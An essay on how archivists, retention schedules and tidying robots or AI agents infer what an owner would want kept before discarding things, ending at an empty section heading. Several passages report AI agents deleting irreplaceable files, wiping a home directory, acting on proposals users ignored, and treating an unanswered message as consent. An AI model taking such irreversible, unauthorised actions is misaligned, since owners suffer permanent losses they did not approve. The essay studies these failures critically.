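# Inferring what people value before discarding it: archival appraisal, retention schedules and tidying robots

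## The task: deciding what to discard when the owner has not said

Anyone who clears out files or a room for somebody else has to decide what that person would want kept, usually without complete instructions. Archivists have worked on a version of this problem for about a century, because institutions produce more paper than anyone can store. Robots that tidy rooms and AI agents that manage files now face it too. They have to use evidence to infer a person's implicit preferences, which are things the person wants but has not stated.

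Take an owner who goes away and leaves two requests. An AI agent is to clear out a laptop, and a robot is to clear a spare room. Between them they come across six things:

- a browser cache, meaning copies of web pages that the browser stored to load them faster
- a tax return from 2019
- a voice recording that nobody has opened since 2014
- three near-identical photos
- a box of cables
- a child's drawing used as a bookmark

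The cache can go, since the browser will rebuild whatever it needs. The other items are harder to judge. The tax return is dull, but the owner may need it if the tax office has questions. The recording could be twenty minutes of noise made by accident in a pocket, or the voice of a parent who has since died. One of the photos may be the only one in which everybody's eyes are open. One of the cables may fit a device that nobody sells any more. The drawing looks like scrap paper, but it may matter to the owner.

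Short requests of this kind leave out exceptions that the speaker expects the listener to infer. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents respect them. For example, "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup, so an agent that deletes the largest old files may destroy work that nobody can replace. The test covers 16 models and 205 simulated scenarios in which an agent could discover the unstated requirements by looking around first. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. This result overstates how often agents fail on everyday requests, because the test excludes every scenario that all the leading models passed, and stronger models have come out since.

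Framing a request as cleanup, as "Clear out the laptop" does, also affects what an agent preserves. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, attributes 100 of its cases (22.9%) to requests framed as tidying or cleanup. Words such as "clean" and "minimal" shifted the agents' priority from preserving things to making the result look simple.

### Why discarding differs from misplacing

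If a robot puts cables in the wrong cupboard, the owner can move them in a minute. If it puts a drawing in the bin and the bin lorry takes it, nobody can get it back. ISO (2016), the international standards body, defines destruction in its records-management standard as eliminating or deleting a record "beyond any possible reconstruction". A false discard, which means throwing away something the owner would have wanted kept, can therefore be permanent, whereas a false keep can be corrected later. Archivists rely on this asymmetry, because they can reconsider only the things they kept. According to a passage quoted in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, most archivists know that no decision about what to keep is perfect, so they go back and judge again.

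The owner may also never notice the loss, because people look only for things they remember owning. They would search for a misplaced passport but not for a forgotten recording, even if they might have been very glad to come across it.

The original tapes of the first moonwalk show how long a loss can go unnoticed. In July 1969 three tracking stations recorded the raw television signal from the Moon in case the live relay failed. The raw pictures were much sharper than the ones the public saw, because converting the signal for broadcast degraded it. According to NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center held the tapes for some months, reviewed them, decided that the Apollo programme no longer needed the data and sent the tapes to storage. Goddard later recalled them. The search team concluded that Goddard either reused the tapes during a shortage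 in the early 1980s or disposed of them (reprinted in SpaceRef, 2009). An all-out search began only some twenty years later. It grew out of a 1997 call from a British author to an Australian observatory about its part in the mission, and NASA concedes that the search might never have begun without that call.

Nobody complained in those twenty years, but that was no evidence that Goddard had decided well. Article 18 of the United Nations convention on international sales, as quoted in the digest from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, sets a similar rule for contracts: "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance."

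AI agents are worse at making this distinction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. In one history the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. Across four models and six memory set-ups, no combination got both halves right in more than 23% of pairs. An agent that always asks also fails this test, so the score does not measure overreach alone. One agent carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored, and 53% once the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to what it could see. All four were small, cheap models, and the strongest agents may do better.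 The same mechanism is still a worry in a clear-out, because an agent that throws away the cables, hears nothing and stores "cables can go" as the owner's wish will throw away the next box more confidently without having learned what the owner wants.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a desk-clearing robot whose controlling agent sensibly reasons that seeing an object on a desk does not justify discarding it. The agent loads a set of tidying rules, notifies the absent user and, without waiting for a reply, has the robot drop an empty juice bottle in the bin. That is fine for a juice bottle, but with the drawing, the same routine would treat an unread message as consent to throw it away.

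### Three existing approaches

Appraisal is the archivist's decision about which records to keep, for how long, and why. It was developed to choose which of an institution's records to keep permanently. A record is a document made or received in the course of some activity and kept as evidence of it. Archivists disagree about much else in the definition, but according to Anne Gilliland, an archival scholar quoted by the Society of American Archivists, they always tie a record to some action, transaction or event. The tax return easily fits this definition, but the drawing fits only if someone knows who drew it and when. The Society says archivists may consider where records came from, what they contain, whether they are authentic and complete, what condition they are in and what it costs to preserve them. Market price is a separate matter, so a drawing that would sell for little could still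 be worth keeping.

Retention schedules instead settle what to do with a whole class of records before anyone has looked at the individual items. A retention schedule is a standing rule that sets how long to keep each class and what happens to it afterwards. According to the Society of American Archivists' *retention schedule* entry, the classes are usually series, groups of records that belong together, and their disposition may be destruction, transfer or permanent keeping. Under one definition in the glossary of InterPARES, an international research project on preserving digital records, the schedule identifies which records have archival value and authorises the destruction of everything else, on a continuing basis, as each period runs out. The people who set the periods balance the possible value of the information against the cost of storing it, and the Society of American Archivists'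 *retention period* entry allows exceptions for lawsuits and for records that turn out to have unexpected value. A schedule can cover the tax return, but hardly anyone has written one that covers children's drawings.

Roboticists who study object rearrangement want a machine to decide where each object should go and how to get it there. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as bringing a physical environment into a specified goal state. The experimenter may specify that state with coordinates, a photograph, a sentence or a list of conditions, or may let the robot look round the tidy room beforehand so that it can "make it like it was before". In every version, somebody has already decided how the finished room should look. Batra and colleagues also leave out tasks that destroy or transform an object, such as cutting and sanding. Newer benchmarks supply the household's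 habits instead of a description of the finished room. In the room-tidying tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot has a household memory that records where belongings are kept and how to sort waste. The robot has to recognise the waste, but the objects in each scene are already divided into belongings and waste, whereas in the spare room nobody has yet made that division.

### Inferring a preference from behaviour

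All these approaches guess at value from signs of it, and there is a standard way to make such guesses. The agent starts with a prior, its estimate before looking at the evidence. It then works out how likely the evidence would be if the owner valued the item and how likely if the owner did not, and compares the two to decide how far to revise that estimate.

In an invented example, people have 200 old voice recordings on their laptops and value 100 of them. People rarely replay even the recordings they treasure, so 60 of the valued recordings have gone unopened for a decade, against 90 of the others. The owners therefore value 60 of the 150 unopened recordings, or 40%. Knowing that a recording has gone unopened for a decade lowers the estimated probability that its owner values it from 50% to 40%, which hardly justifies deleting it. For the cache, with a prior of 1%, the same evidence lowers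 the estimate to about 0.7%. Almost all the difference between the two items comes from the prior, and an agent that looked only at dates of last use would miss it.

The hard part is saying how likely a piece of behaviour is, given what somebody wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often a choice that the person never announces. Their example is a pair of shoes lined up at an entrance. Shoes do not line themselves up, so somebody took the trouble, and a robot can learn from that. They represent what the person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume that people choose well most of the time but not always:

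P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person chooses. At zero they pick at random, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. As β grows towards infinity, they come closer to always picking the best option. Suppose that keeping the drawing is worth two units more to the owner than binning it. The owner keeps it 88% of the time if β is 1, and 98% if β is 2. An owner with the opposite taste and a β of 1 would keep it only 12% of the time. If the agent knows that β is 1 and thinks the two tastes equally likely, then seeing the owner keep the drawing should make it 88% confident that the owner prefers to keep it.

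That conclusion holds only if the owner was choosing between keeping the item and throwing it away. Someone who grabbed the nearest piece of paper to mark a page was choosing between pieces of paper. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since the observer has to assume a set of options and may assume the wrong one. The risk is greatest when the owner did nothing. Leaving a recording on a laptop for twelve years counts as a decision to keep it only if the owner remembered it was there.

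Even if the agent knew the options, it would face a second difficulty, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, and this problem arises in both fields. An owner might keep a drawing in a book because they treasure it or because they needed a bookmark. Economists often model erratic choices as sensible responses to something the observer cannot see, so an owner who seems careless with the photos may have a reason that is not recorded on the laptop.

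The method can work very well with enough data. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But drivers choose routes every day and quickly find out when they have chosen badly, whereas the owner of the spare room put a drawing in a book only once. The owner may also not have made up their mind. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the person already acts nearly optimally, which is a poor assumption about somebody who is still learning. An owner who has kept three near-identical photos may want all three, but more likely meant to pick one and never got round to it.

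### Two kinds of error, four questions

An agent can lose the drawing through a value error, by wrongly judging that the owner does not care about it, or through an execution error, by correctly judging that the drawing matters and the cables do not but then tipping the wrong box into the bin. Software agents make execution errors too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites one that tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" is shorthand for that directory. The owner suffers the same loss either way, but the two errors need largely different remedies. Better inference about the owner would not have saved the home directory, and even faultless file handling will not save a recording that the agent has misjudged.

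The search for the moonwalk tapes led to a retired engineer in Canberra who had been right to want to keep a copy of the original recording but had kept the wrong reel. The reel was in his garage, and he had kept it for 36 years, believing it was the copy. When NASA played it in 2004, it held chatter and simulation data from October 1967. He supposed that he had picked up the wrong reel in the confusion of the day.

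Any method for deciding what to discard, whether an archivist, a records manager or a robot applies it, can then face the same four questions:

1. Whose value does it estimate?
2. From what evidence?
3. What does it do when the evidence is thin?
4. Which errors does it make?

The second question is partly about which evidence to collect. *FileGram* (2026), a benchmark built on generated histories of file use, found that the contents of a workspace identify a user's habits much less well than the log of what the user did to the files. An agent may abstain at the third question, leaving an item alone because the evidence does not settle what to do with it. How much doubt should stop the agent depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

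Goddard's review of the tapes does reasonably well on the middle two questions. The staff looked at what the tapes contained, held them for months and then put them in storage, which left years for someone to object. Whether they made an error depends on the answer to the first question. They asked what the Apollo programme needed, and the programme did not need the tapes. *NASA Addresses Controversy Over 'Lost Tapes' of Apollo 11 Moonwalk* quotes a later statement in which NASA maintained that no footage is missing, since Houston received all the video during the mission. But enthusiasts and former contractors wanted the sharper pictures and had spent thousands of hours looking for them.

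## Whose values count: the creator, the archivist or society

Whether Goddard was right to let the moonwalk tapes go depends partly on who was entitled to decide. Archivists have given three main answers. Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, left the choice to whoever created the records. Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, gave it to archivists, who were to choose with later users in mind. Hans Booms, of the German Federal Archives, wanted archivists to follow the values of the society that produced the records. An agent clearing out a laptop or a spare room needs an answer too, because a drawing that means little to the owner may mean a great deal to the child who made it.

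### Jenkinson: the creator selects

Jenkinson published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when British archivists were facing the paperwork of the First World War. By one estimate, the war's records were as bulky as everything the Public Record Office already held. Jenkinson built his argument on a definition quoted in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002). He defined an archive document as one that somebody drew up or used in the course of a transaction, and that the people responsible for the transaction, or their successors, then kept for their own information.

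A clerk files a receipt to prove that the firm has paid, not to impress historians. Jenkinson called this quality of records impartiality. A record can be impartial even if its writer was dishonest, as Hohmann explains in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016). A lying letter to a supplier is still good evidence of what the firm told the supplier. Jenkinson also thought that documents depend on one another for their meaning, since one piece of business usually leaves traces in several of them. In his view, an archivist who picks out the important ones does damage by splitting up papers that belong together and by adding a personal judgement about what posterity should see. He did not trust historians with the choice either, because they would favour their own research.

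He therefore left destruction to the office that had created the records. Later generations might deplore what an office threw away, he wrote, but they could not call it illegitimate. By that standard, Goddard did nothing wrong. Jenkinson's one condition was that the office should consider only its practical needs, not the history it was leaving behind. His "Golden Rule" for administrators was that their papers should be so complete and orderly that, if an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor could carry on with the least possible inconvenience. The archivist would then keep everything that arrived except exact copies.

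An agent built on this principle would carry out only the selections the owner had already made. It would empty the recycle bin, remove files that exactly match another file and leave nearly everything else alone. It could also clear the cache. Jenkinson thought of an archival document as something that "someone decided to stick" into a file "rather than the bin", but the browser wrote the cache automatically, so nobody decided to keep it. The tax return, the recording, the drawing, the cables and all three photos would stay. The agent would rarely make a false discard, but it would leave the spare room as full as before.

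Jenkinson wrote the Golden Rule for offices sorting their own working papers, and it suits only the part of a home that resembles an office. The agent could do more of the sorting if it used the rule as a test and kept whatever a stranger would need to run the household. It would then save the tax return and perhaps the cables, but it would throw away the recording and the drawing, because nobody needs them to pay the bills.

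The most serious objection is that creators may have something to hide. Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist whom Hohmann quotes, argued that Jenkinson's approach would let administrative whim or state ideology pervert what archives hold. Hohmann replies that Jenkinson never claimed the surviving records were good or trustworthy. They matter because they result from the creator's real decisions, so even a bad selection is evidence about the people who made it.

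This reply works only if somebody can tell that papers are missing. Jenkinson's condition forbids an office from shredding a file to protect the office's place in history, but an archivist who waits for papers to arrive cannot enforce that condition. For an agent, the objection is weaker when the papers concern only the owner, because an owner who deletes an embarrassing diary is expressing the kind of preference the agent is supposed to respect. The objection is stronger when the owner deletes the accounts of a flat that three people share.

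Critics also complained about bulk. Gerald Ham, an American archivist, said that leaving the choice to the creator solved the problem of volume by ignoring it. Jenkinson's answer was that offices should make and keep fewer papers. Hohmann finds this of limited value to anyone whose records already exist. It is also odd to bar archivists from choosing among existing records but let them influence which ones are created. Towards the end of his career Jenkinson conceded that selection for research was inevitable, though he still denied that it was the archivist's job. Tschan notes the irony that German bombs later destroyed about 60% of the First World War records that had prompted the *Manual*.

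Acting early is still good advice for files on a laptop. If an agent asks the owner to choose among three photos on the day they take them, the owner remembers the occasion, but years later they may not know why there are three.

### Schellenberg: value to other people

Schellenberg had more paper to deal with than Jenkinson. According to a history of the National Archives that Tschan cites, the US government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in all its previous history. Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous", and Schellenberg called Jenkinson "an old fossil".

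In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), republished online as *Archives and Records Management Resources*, Schellenberg argued that destroying records saves money and helps scholars, who cannot find their way through everything a modern government produces. He distinguished a record's primary value, which is its usefulness to the agency that created it for administration, finance, law or daily operations, from its secondary value, which is its lasting usefulness to other agencies and private users. Secondary value is the reason to archive a record. The tax return has primary value for as long as the tax office might ask about it. It may gain secondary value in fifty years, if a grandchild wants to know what the family lived on.

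Schellenberg further divided secondary value into evidential and informational value. Evidential value lies in what records show about how the body that produced them was organised and worked. Informational value lies in what they contain about the people, places and events that the body dealt with. A census form, for example, shows little about how the census office worked but a good deal about one family. He made the distinction for convenience and accepted that a record could have both values.

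To find evidential value, Schellenberg told archivists to look at all of an agency's records together and to ask three sets of questions:

1. Which offices made the decisions about organisation, programmes and policy, and which files reflect those decisions?
2. Which of the agency's functions do the records relate to, and are these the functions it existed to perform?
3. Within each function, which records show how managers directed the work, which ones summarise it, which are duplicates, and which are worth keeping as specimens of routine?

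The records staff of the Office of Price Administration, which controlled American prices and rationing during the Second World War, used questions like these to reduce the records of its main programmes to less than 1% of the total. Schellenberg thought any archivist would accept the principle, since an accountable government should at least keep evidence of how it worked.

He also noticed that more important matters were less likely to have complete records, because people settled them in meetings or by telephone. The same is true at home, where a family may have a thick folder of electricity bills but only one scribbled note from the evening they decided who would look after a grandmother. An agent that judged importance by the amount of paper would keep the bills rather than the note.

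Schellenberg proposed three tests for informational value: uniqueness, form and importance. Uniqueness depends on whether the same information exists elsewhere in as complete and usable a form, and whether there are other copies of the document. Form covers how concentrated the information is, the record's physical state and how conveniently it is arranged. Importance depends on who would want the information and for what. He told archivists to apply importance last, because they can settle the other two with facts, whereas importance belongs to "the realm of the imponderable".

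Census schedules show how the tests combine. Published statistics already contain most of what scholars need from the schedules, which is a reason not to keep the originals. But someone studying how a nationality group moved around the country may be able to identify its members only by their names, which the statistics leave out. The schedules also record many facts about each person in a small space. The National Archives therefore kept the schedules from 1790 to 1880, although few large archives elsewhere preserved such records.

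The uniqueness test suits an agent well because software can compare files, search backups for copies and check whether a shop still sells a cable. The cached pages are mostly still online. The three photos are nearly identical, apart from small differences such as closed eyes. The recording and the drawing probably exist nowhere else. From this the agent can work out which items could be replaced, but not which losses would matter, since a twenty-minute recording of noise from inside a pocket is also unique.

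The other two tests, form and importance, need more care. In 1956 Schellenberg counted tape recordings as a poor form of record, because people commonly needed expensive equipment to play them. The owner's laptop can play the 2014 recording at no cost, so an agent that applied Schellenberg's text literally would mark the recording down for a defect it doesn't have. His test of importance suits a home even less, because sentiment may be the best reason for keeping anything in a spare room. He associated sentimental value with heroes, dramatic episodes and famous places, gave the Emancipation Proclamation as his example, and warned archivists to keep a sense of proportion about such value.

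Schellenberg did not expect anyone to apply his tests mechanically. He concluded that appraisal standards "can never be made precise" and serve at best as guidelines. He wanted archivists to analyse the records thoroughly rather than rely on intuition, and to consult experts if they still could not decide. Half a century later, the National Archives (2007) still told its staff that appraisal "is not a rote exercise".

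Schellenberg's example was a collection from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending. The records dated from 1776 to 1900 and filled more than 65,000 cubic feet. Staff specialists at the National Archives reviewed them before the archives brought in outside experts on military history, the American West and public administration. Schellenberg wanted the archivist to establish what was unique and usable before consulting anyone else. An agent could do the same before it contacts the owner's sister about the recording. If it can tell her that the recording is the only copy, lasts twenty minutes and dates from 2014, she may be able to answer at once. She may also want to keep everything. Schellenberg warned that any scholar with a little ingenuity could find a reason to keep almost any record, and a relative could do the same.

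The main objection to this is that archivists have to guess what future researchers will want. Jenkinson had said that no amount of scholarship would let anyone choose with certainty. Ham said that an archivist who followed research interests became a weathervane, turning with every change of fashion among historians. Schellenberg partly acknowledged the problem when he asked how an archivist could know which of the millions of people in modern records would become notable.

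He replied that the guess should wait until the facts about uniqueness and form had reduced the pile. He also welcomed disagreement, because if archivists judge differently, one institution may keep what another discards. This is a sensible way to spread risk across a country with many archives, but it doesn't help with the drawing. There is only one drawing, so no other agent will have kept it.

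### Booms: value as contemporaries saw it

Booms (1972) argued in *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, published in English in 1987, that documents have no value in themselves, because people can call a thing valuable only in relation to something else. Archivists therefore need a standard to judge their records against, and Booms thought that German archivists had tried several without success. Some had relied on *Fingerspitzengefühl*, a subtle intuition that came with experience. Others had ranked records by the standing of the office that produced them, with ministries near the top, which made sense only to people who already thought that the state mattered most. Others still had tried to predict what historians would ask, which Booms regarded as prophecy.

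Booms was partly answering Hans-Joachim Schreckenbach, an East German archivist who had claimed that only a socialist society could solve the problem of appraisal. Booms read the East German guidelines and found that, despite their Marxist vocabulary, they ranked records by the function and position of the office that had created them, much as West German archivists had proposed in 1957.

Booms's standard was the value that people attached to events when they happened, and archivists were not to apply the values of their own day. An archivist would take one area of responsibility, such as a municipality or an industry, over a fairly short period and read the public opinion published during it. The archivist would then compare what people had said, done and failed to do with what the public had demanded and expected. Removing exaggerations and passing excitements would leave a list of the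 events and developments that mattered to contemporaries. This list, which Booms called a documentation plan, would guide the choice of records. The method has one clear advantage over predicting what future researchers will need, because people in the past have left evidence of what they cared about.

The evidence may be misleading, though. Booms assumed that public opinion had been free to develop, so his plan doesn't suit periods of heavy censorship. Even a free press prints some people's views far more often than others'. According to Tschan, Booms gave up studying opinion polls and social dynamics as unworkable. The committees that were to review the documentation plan also failed, because the historians on them thought the most important records were the ones most useful for their own research. Booms turned instead to the functions of the bodies that society had set up to meet its needs.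 This approach is close to macroappraisal, which judges records by the activity that produced them.

That change can be defended as keeping the same standard but using different evidence, since the work a society sets up institutions to do may show what it values better than its newspapers do. Terry Eastwood, a Canadian archival scholar whom Tschan quotes, was not satisfied, because an archivist who calls an institution significant still has to say what it is significant in relation to.

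In a spare room, the relevant "society" is the people who were around when the item arrived. An agent following Booms would look at the household's messages and photos from that time. If the owner sent the grandparents a picture of a child's drawing on the day the child finished it, somebody evidently treasured it. A 2014 message about having recorded a father's stories would be strong evidence of what an old recording contains and why it mattered.

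The method is much worse for useful things. Everybody may have wanted a cable in 2012, when the family had the camera it fitted, but the camera may have gone since. Like the newspapers, the family's messages also mostly reflect the people who write the most. An owner who put the drawing in the book beside the bed and said nothing about it would leave no sign of affection in them.

An agent with no messages to read can fall back on what people in general tend to keep. This is a reasonable prior, but it reflects the preferences of strangers, probably ones living today, whereas Booms wanted the judgement of people who were there at the time. A living owner's current wishes also override his standard, which he wrote for records whose period was over. If the owner now says that the drawing can go, the agent should not refuse because of an affectionate message from ten years ago.

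### Private papers

All three men wrote mainly about public institutions, so their ideas may not apply to a home. Pollard's *The Appraisal of Personal Papers* traces the neglect of private papers back to the first manual of archival theory, which three Dutch archivists published in 1898. They defined archives as the documents of administrative bodies and left private papers to libraries. Jenkinson's definition included private transactions, but he placed little value on personal writing. He described a German chancellor's memoirs as "supplementary evidences, possibly valuable", and did not count them as archives in the primary sense.

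Schellenberg defined both of his secondary values in terms of government. He also remarked that private manuscripts often have a meaning of their own, whereas public records lose much of theirs when nobody knows which activity produced them. If he was right, an agent has less need to know which folder a love letter came from than it does for an invoice. But the child's drawing does not fit his remark well, because a stranger who didn't know who drew it would see only scrap paper.

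Archivists who did collect personal papers mostly adopted Schellenberg's concern with research. Pollard quotes Mary Lynn McCree, who said that the archivist's primary responsibility was to build a focused collection that informs scholars. McCree suggested choosing items within a collection by relying on published history, one's own knowledge of the subject or the advice of specialists. None of these would help with sorting the spare room, which historians have not studied.

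Collecting for researchers also skews what survives. Graeme Powell studied a guide to manuscript collections in Australia and found that politicians and writers predominated. He attributed this partly to the political and literary historians who were always in the reading rooms and worked closely with the librarians. The number of women's collections had grown, but many of the women were writers, and there were few papers from women in most other walks of life. An agent that keeps whatever somebody has asked about would make the same mistake with a family's belongings. It would keep the old photos that one relative is always asking for and discard the things that a quieter relative loved.

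Adrian Cunningham, an Australian archivist, objected to the narrow definition of a record. He thought that diaries and literary drafts were records because of what they give evidence of, whether or not they had been part of a transaction. Pollard proposed borrowing from Booms and from macroappraisal, and asking about the society a person lived in, what the person did and why they created the papers. The last question is the most useful for an agent. A person may write a diary to remember, to calm down after a bad day or to have something to show the grandchildren, and each motive gives a different reason for keeping or destroying it.

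Most of this literature concerns whose papers an institution should acquire. It offers little help to an agent in a spare room, which has to choose among one known person's belongings. When Pollard reviewed the field in 2001, the only professional work she found on choosing individual items within a personal collection dealt with literary manuscripts.

### Owner, household and later self

Schellenberg defined secondary value as value to somebody other than the creator. So an agent that keeps the drawing for the child's sake is not inferring the owner's preference, unless the owner cares what the child wants.

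Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drawing is worth 1 to the owner and 10 to the child, and that saving the space and avoiding the clutter is worth 2. An agent that counts only the owner's pleasure in the drawing throws it away. An agent that also gives the child's interest a weight of w keeps the drawing when 1 + 10w is greater than 2, so any weight above 0.1 is enough.

The agent can arrive at w in two ways. It can estimate how much the owner cares about the child's wishes, which for most parents will be far above 0.1. This is still inference about the owner, so the owner's behaviour can provide evidence for it. Alternatively, the agent can give the child's wishes weight in their own right, regardless of how much the owner cares about them. Observing the owner cannot establish whether the agent should do that, so whoever designs or instructs it has to decide.

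Co-owners have a stronger claim than relatives. If the cables belong to the owner's flatmate, the owner's permission is not enough to discard them, however confidently the agent has inferred it. Jenkinson's principle supports this, since he allowed only the people responsible for the records to destroy them. It also shows why an agent should find out who made, bought or used an item before it asks who would miss it. Both the child who made the drawing and the owner who used it have a claim to it.

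An owner's later self is a harder case. Schellenberg usually had outsiders in mind when he wrote about secondary value, but in a passage that Tschan quotes, he said that archives also serve the bodies that created them. A person may want the recording at seventy for reasons they did not have at forty. Predicting those reasons is no easier than predicting what historians will study, so Booms's criticism applies here too. But if the agent keeps the recording, it does not need to predict them, because the older owner can decide. This is a good reason to wait before discarding a sound file that takes up almost no space, but a weaker one for a box of cables that fills half the owner's cupboard in the meantime.

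The interests of relatives and later selves should not always override the owner's. Someone who tells the agent to destroy their old diaries may want nobody to read them, including a curious daughter or their own older self. If the agent secretly keeps a copy for the family, it overrides a clear instruction about something private. Jenkinson's deference to the creator is most convincing here, because the owner wrote the diaries and has explicitly chosen to destroy them. The owner has said nothing about the drawing, so the agent has no instruction that would justify setting aside the child's interest.

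## Judging an item by the activity it served

Schellenberg and Booms expected archivists to read a great deal before choosing what to keep. From about 1990, Terry Cook of the National Archives of Canada developed a method that let archivists postpone most of that reading. In macroappraisal, an archivist decides which of an institution's activities matter most, predicts which offices hold the best evidence of them, and only then opens files to test the prediction. Cook, as quoted by the Society of American Archivists, described it as a variant of functional analysis, in which archivists look first at how records came about and later at the records themselves. An agent could treat the laptop the same way, first working out what the owner was doing when a file arrived and then judging the file.

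### Why Cook stopped looking for value in records

Cook's first reason for judging records by the activity they served was volume. In *Documentation Strategy* (1992), Cook described a colleague who spent a third of the job on the records of a single federal function, job creation and employment services. It operated from 1,004 offices and produced about three million case files a year, each about one person or application. An archivist who starts with the individual file has no sensible place to begin. In *Building an Archives* (1996), Cook cited an estimate from the 1980s that the Canadian government's paper records alone came to two million books for each archivist to appraise every three years.

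Cook also thought the usual search for value was circular. Archivists had studied some records, turned the kinds of value they found there into criteria, and applied those criteria to the next set of records. This gave them no way to check whether they had started with the right records. If they relied on researchers' interests instead, they ran into Ham's weathervane problem, which Cook (1999) gave as a particular reason for rejecting appraisal by research use. He still wanted people to use archives, but he objected to archivists trying to guess the uses in advance.

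Only the second of these arguments carries over well to an agent. Software can read every document on a laptop in an afternoon, so volume is a much smaller problem than it was in Ottawa. But an agent can't tell from a spreadsheet of unlabelled numbers that they are the only data from the owner's thesis. It has to learn that from the folder, the dates and the emails to a supervisor.

Cook made an exception for medieval documents. So few survive, and historians often know so little about the activity behind them, that an archivist has to infer a document's purpose from the document itself. Modern institutions leave plenty of information about what they were doing. The laptop is like a modern record in this respect, but the child's drawing is closer to a medieval charter because there may be nothing else in the room to explain it.

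### From mandate to records

The Canadian archivists first sorted 156 federal institutions into four priority categories, according to *From the Top Down* (1997) by Bailey, an archivist who used the method. They then studied each institution's legal mandate and ranked its functions.

Cook (2001), in *Appraisal Methodology*, listed signs of an important function, including complex legislation and influence on the rest of government or on society. An archivist can judge that influence from parliamentary debates, news reports and court appeals. Staff numbers and budgets also count, but Cook warned against comparing unlike bodies, such as the Privy Council Office, which has few staff and a small budget, and employment insurance, which occupies thousands of people. Bailey's own work included a similar case, the Social Service Programmes Branch, which had about 270 of its department's 8,729 staff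 but ran the plan through which Ottawa shared the cost of provincial welfare. The archives held almost nothing from the branch, partly because it kept its files in good order and had never needed to ask anyone to take them away.

Next the archivist looks for points where function, structure and citizen interact. The function is what a programme is meant to do, the structure is the agency that carries it out, with its own habits and biases, and the citizen is the person the programme affects. Cook was especially interested in gaps between the official version of a programme and what happened to people.

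This approach can reduce the number of files an archive needs to keep, as it did for disability pensions. For ten years the archives had sampled the pension programme's medical files, and the sample filled 382.5 metres of shelving. Bailey then appraised the Pension Appeals Board, the last level of appeal, and found that each of its case files opened with a complete copy of the original application and everything the lower levels had added. Because the board's files documented ordinary dealings with the programme as well as disputes, the archivists decided to take no routine client files from below that level.

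Before opening the records, the archivist predicts in writing which office holds the critical ones and how many will be enough. Cook aimed for "sufficient evidence" rather than all possible evidence. When the National Capital Commission took land from the front yards of 1,000 homeowners to widen a road, it produced more than 100 metres of case files and one thick file that summarised every owner's situation and compensation. The archives would normally take only the thick file.

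The archivist then tests the prediction by spot-checking categories of records, starting with published reports and policy files. Case files come near the end, because by then the archivist knows how much of their information exists elsewhere. Finally, the archivist looks for individual files worth keeping as exceptions, such as controversial or precedent-setting cases.

### How well the predictions held up

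Bailey applied the method to four bodies of health and welfare records, and each time she revised her prediction after looking at the files. At the Income Security Programmes Branch, which had 45 kilometres of files, she expected to keep the large computer systems that held data on people's benefits, but she left them out because the policy division had already produced detailed statistics from them. At the Drugs Directorate, she expected the 14,126 metres of drug evaluation files to be very valuable, but concluded that they were not worth keeping in full.

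The Medical Research Council spent about 97% of its budget on grants and awards, and under an earlier schedule the archives had been taking every grant file. Bailey predicted that the files on individual grants would be less valuable than the policy and committee files, and she was mostly right. But she found that files on awards to distinguished scientists often covered a whole career, and she kept those.

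These cases are good evidence that the test matters, but weaker evidence that macroappraisal selects the right records. Bailey carried out all four appraisals herself and judged the results by how well they documented the functions she had ranked, without checking them against what people later looked for. The National Archives of the Netherlands, by contrast, adopted a model in which archivists chose functions and took all the related records without examining them. Bailey thought that went too far, and her own revisions support that view.

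She had more trouble turning her conclusions into instructions. For the Social Service Programmes Branch, she wrote rules such as keeping all files on how the welfare plan's payment process developed. The records staff pointed out that a clerk would have to read every file to apply such a rule, so she went back to lists of file numbers. In another branch, one instruction was to transfer the contents of a labelled cabinet drawer. The archives set up a working group on the problem in 2003, and Bailey reports in *Turning Macro-appraisal Decisions into Archival Holdings* that it developed a method for translating decisions about functions into usable transfer rules.

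An agent has an advantage over a clerk here because it can open every file. It would still struggle with what Bailey called traditional central registries, where several offices put papers on the same subject into one file. A downloads folder presents the same problem. It may contain a thesis source, a boarding pass and a knitting pattern that arrived within the same hour, so the agent can't infer from the folder's name which activity each one served.

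Despite these difficulties, Library and Archives Canada (LAC) still uses a modernised version of the method. Its *A brief history of the LAC macroappraisal methodology for government records* dates the method's introduction to 1991 and a major revision to 1997 onwards. Thirty years of use shows that a government can run such a system, though an archive would also be slow to abandon one it had organised its staff and paperwork around.

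### Deciding first what should exist

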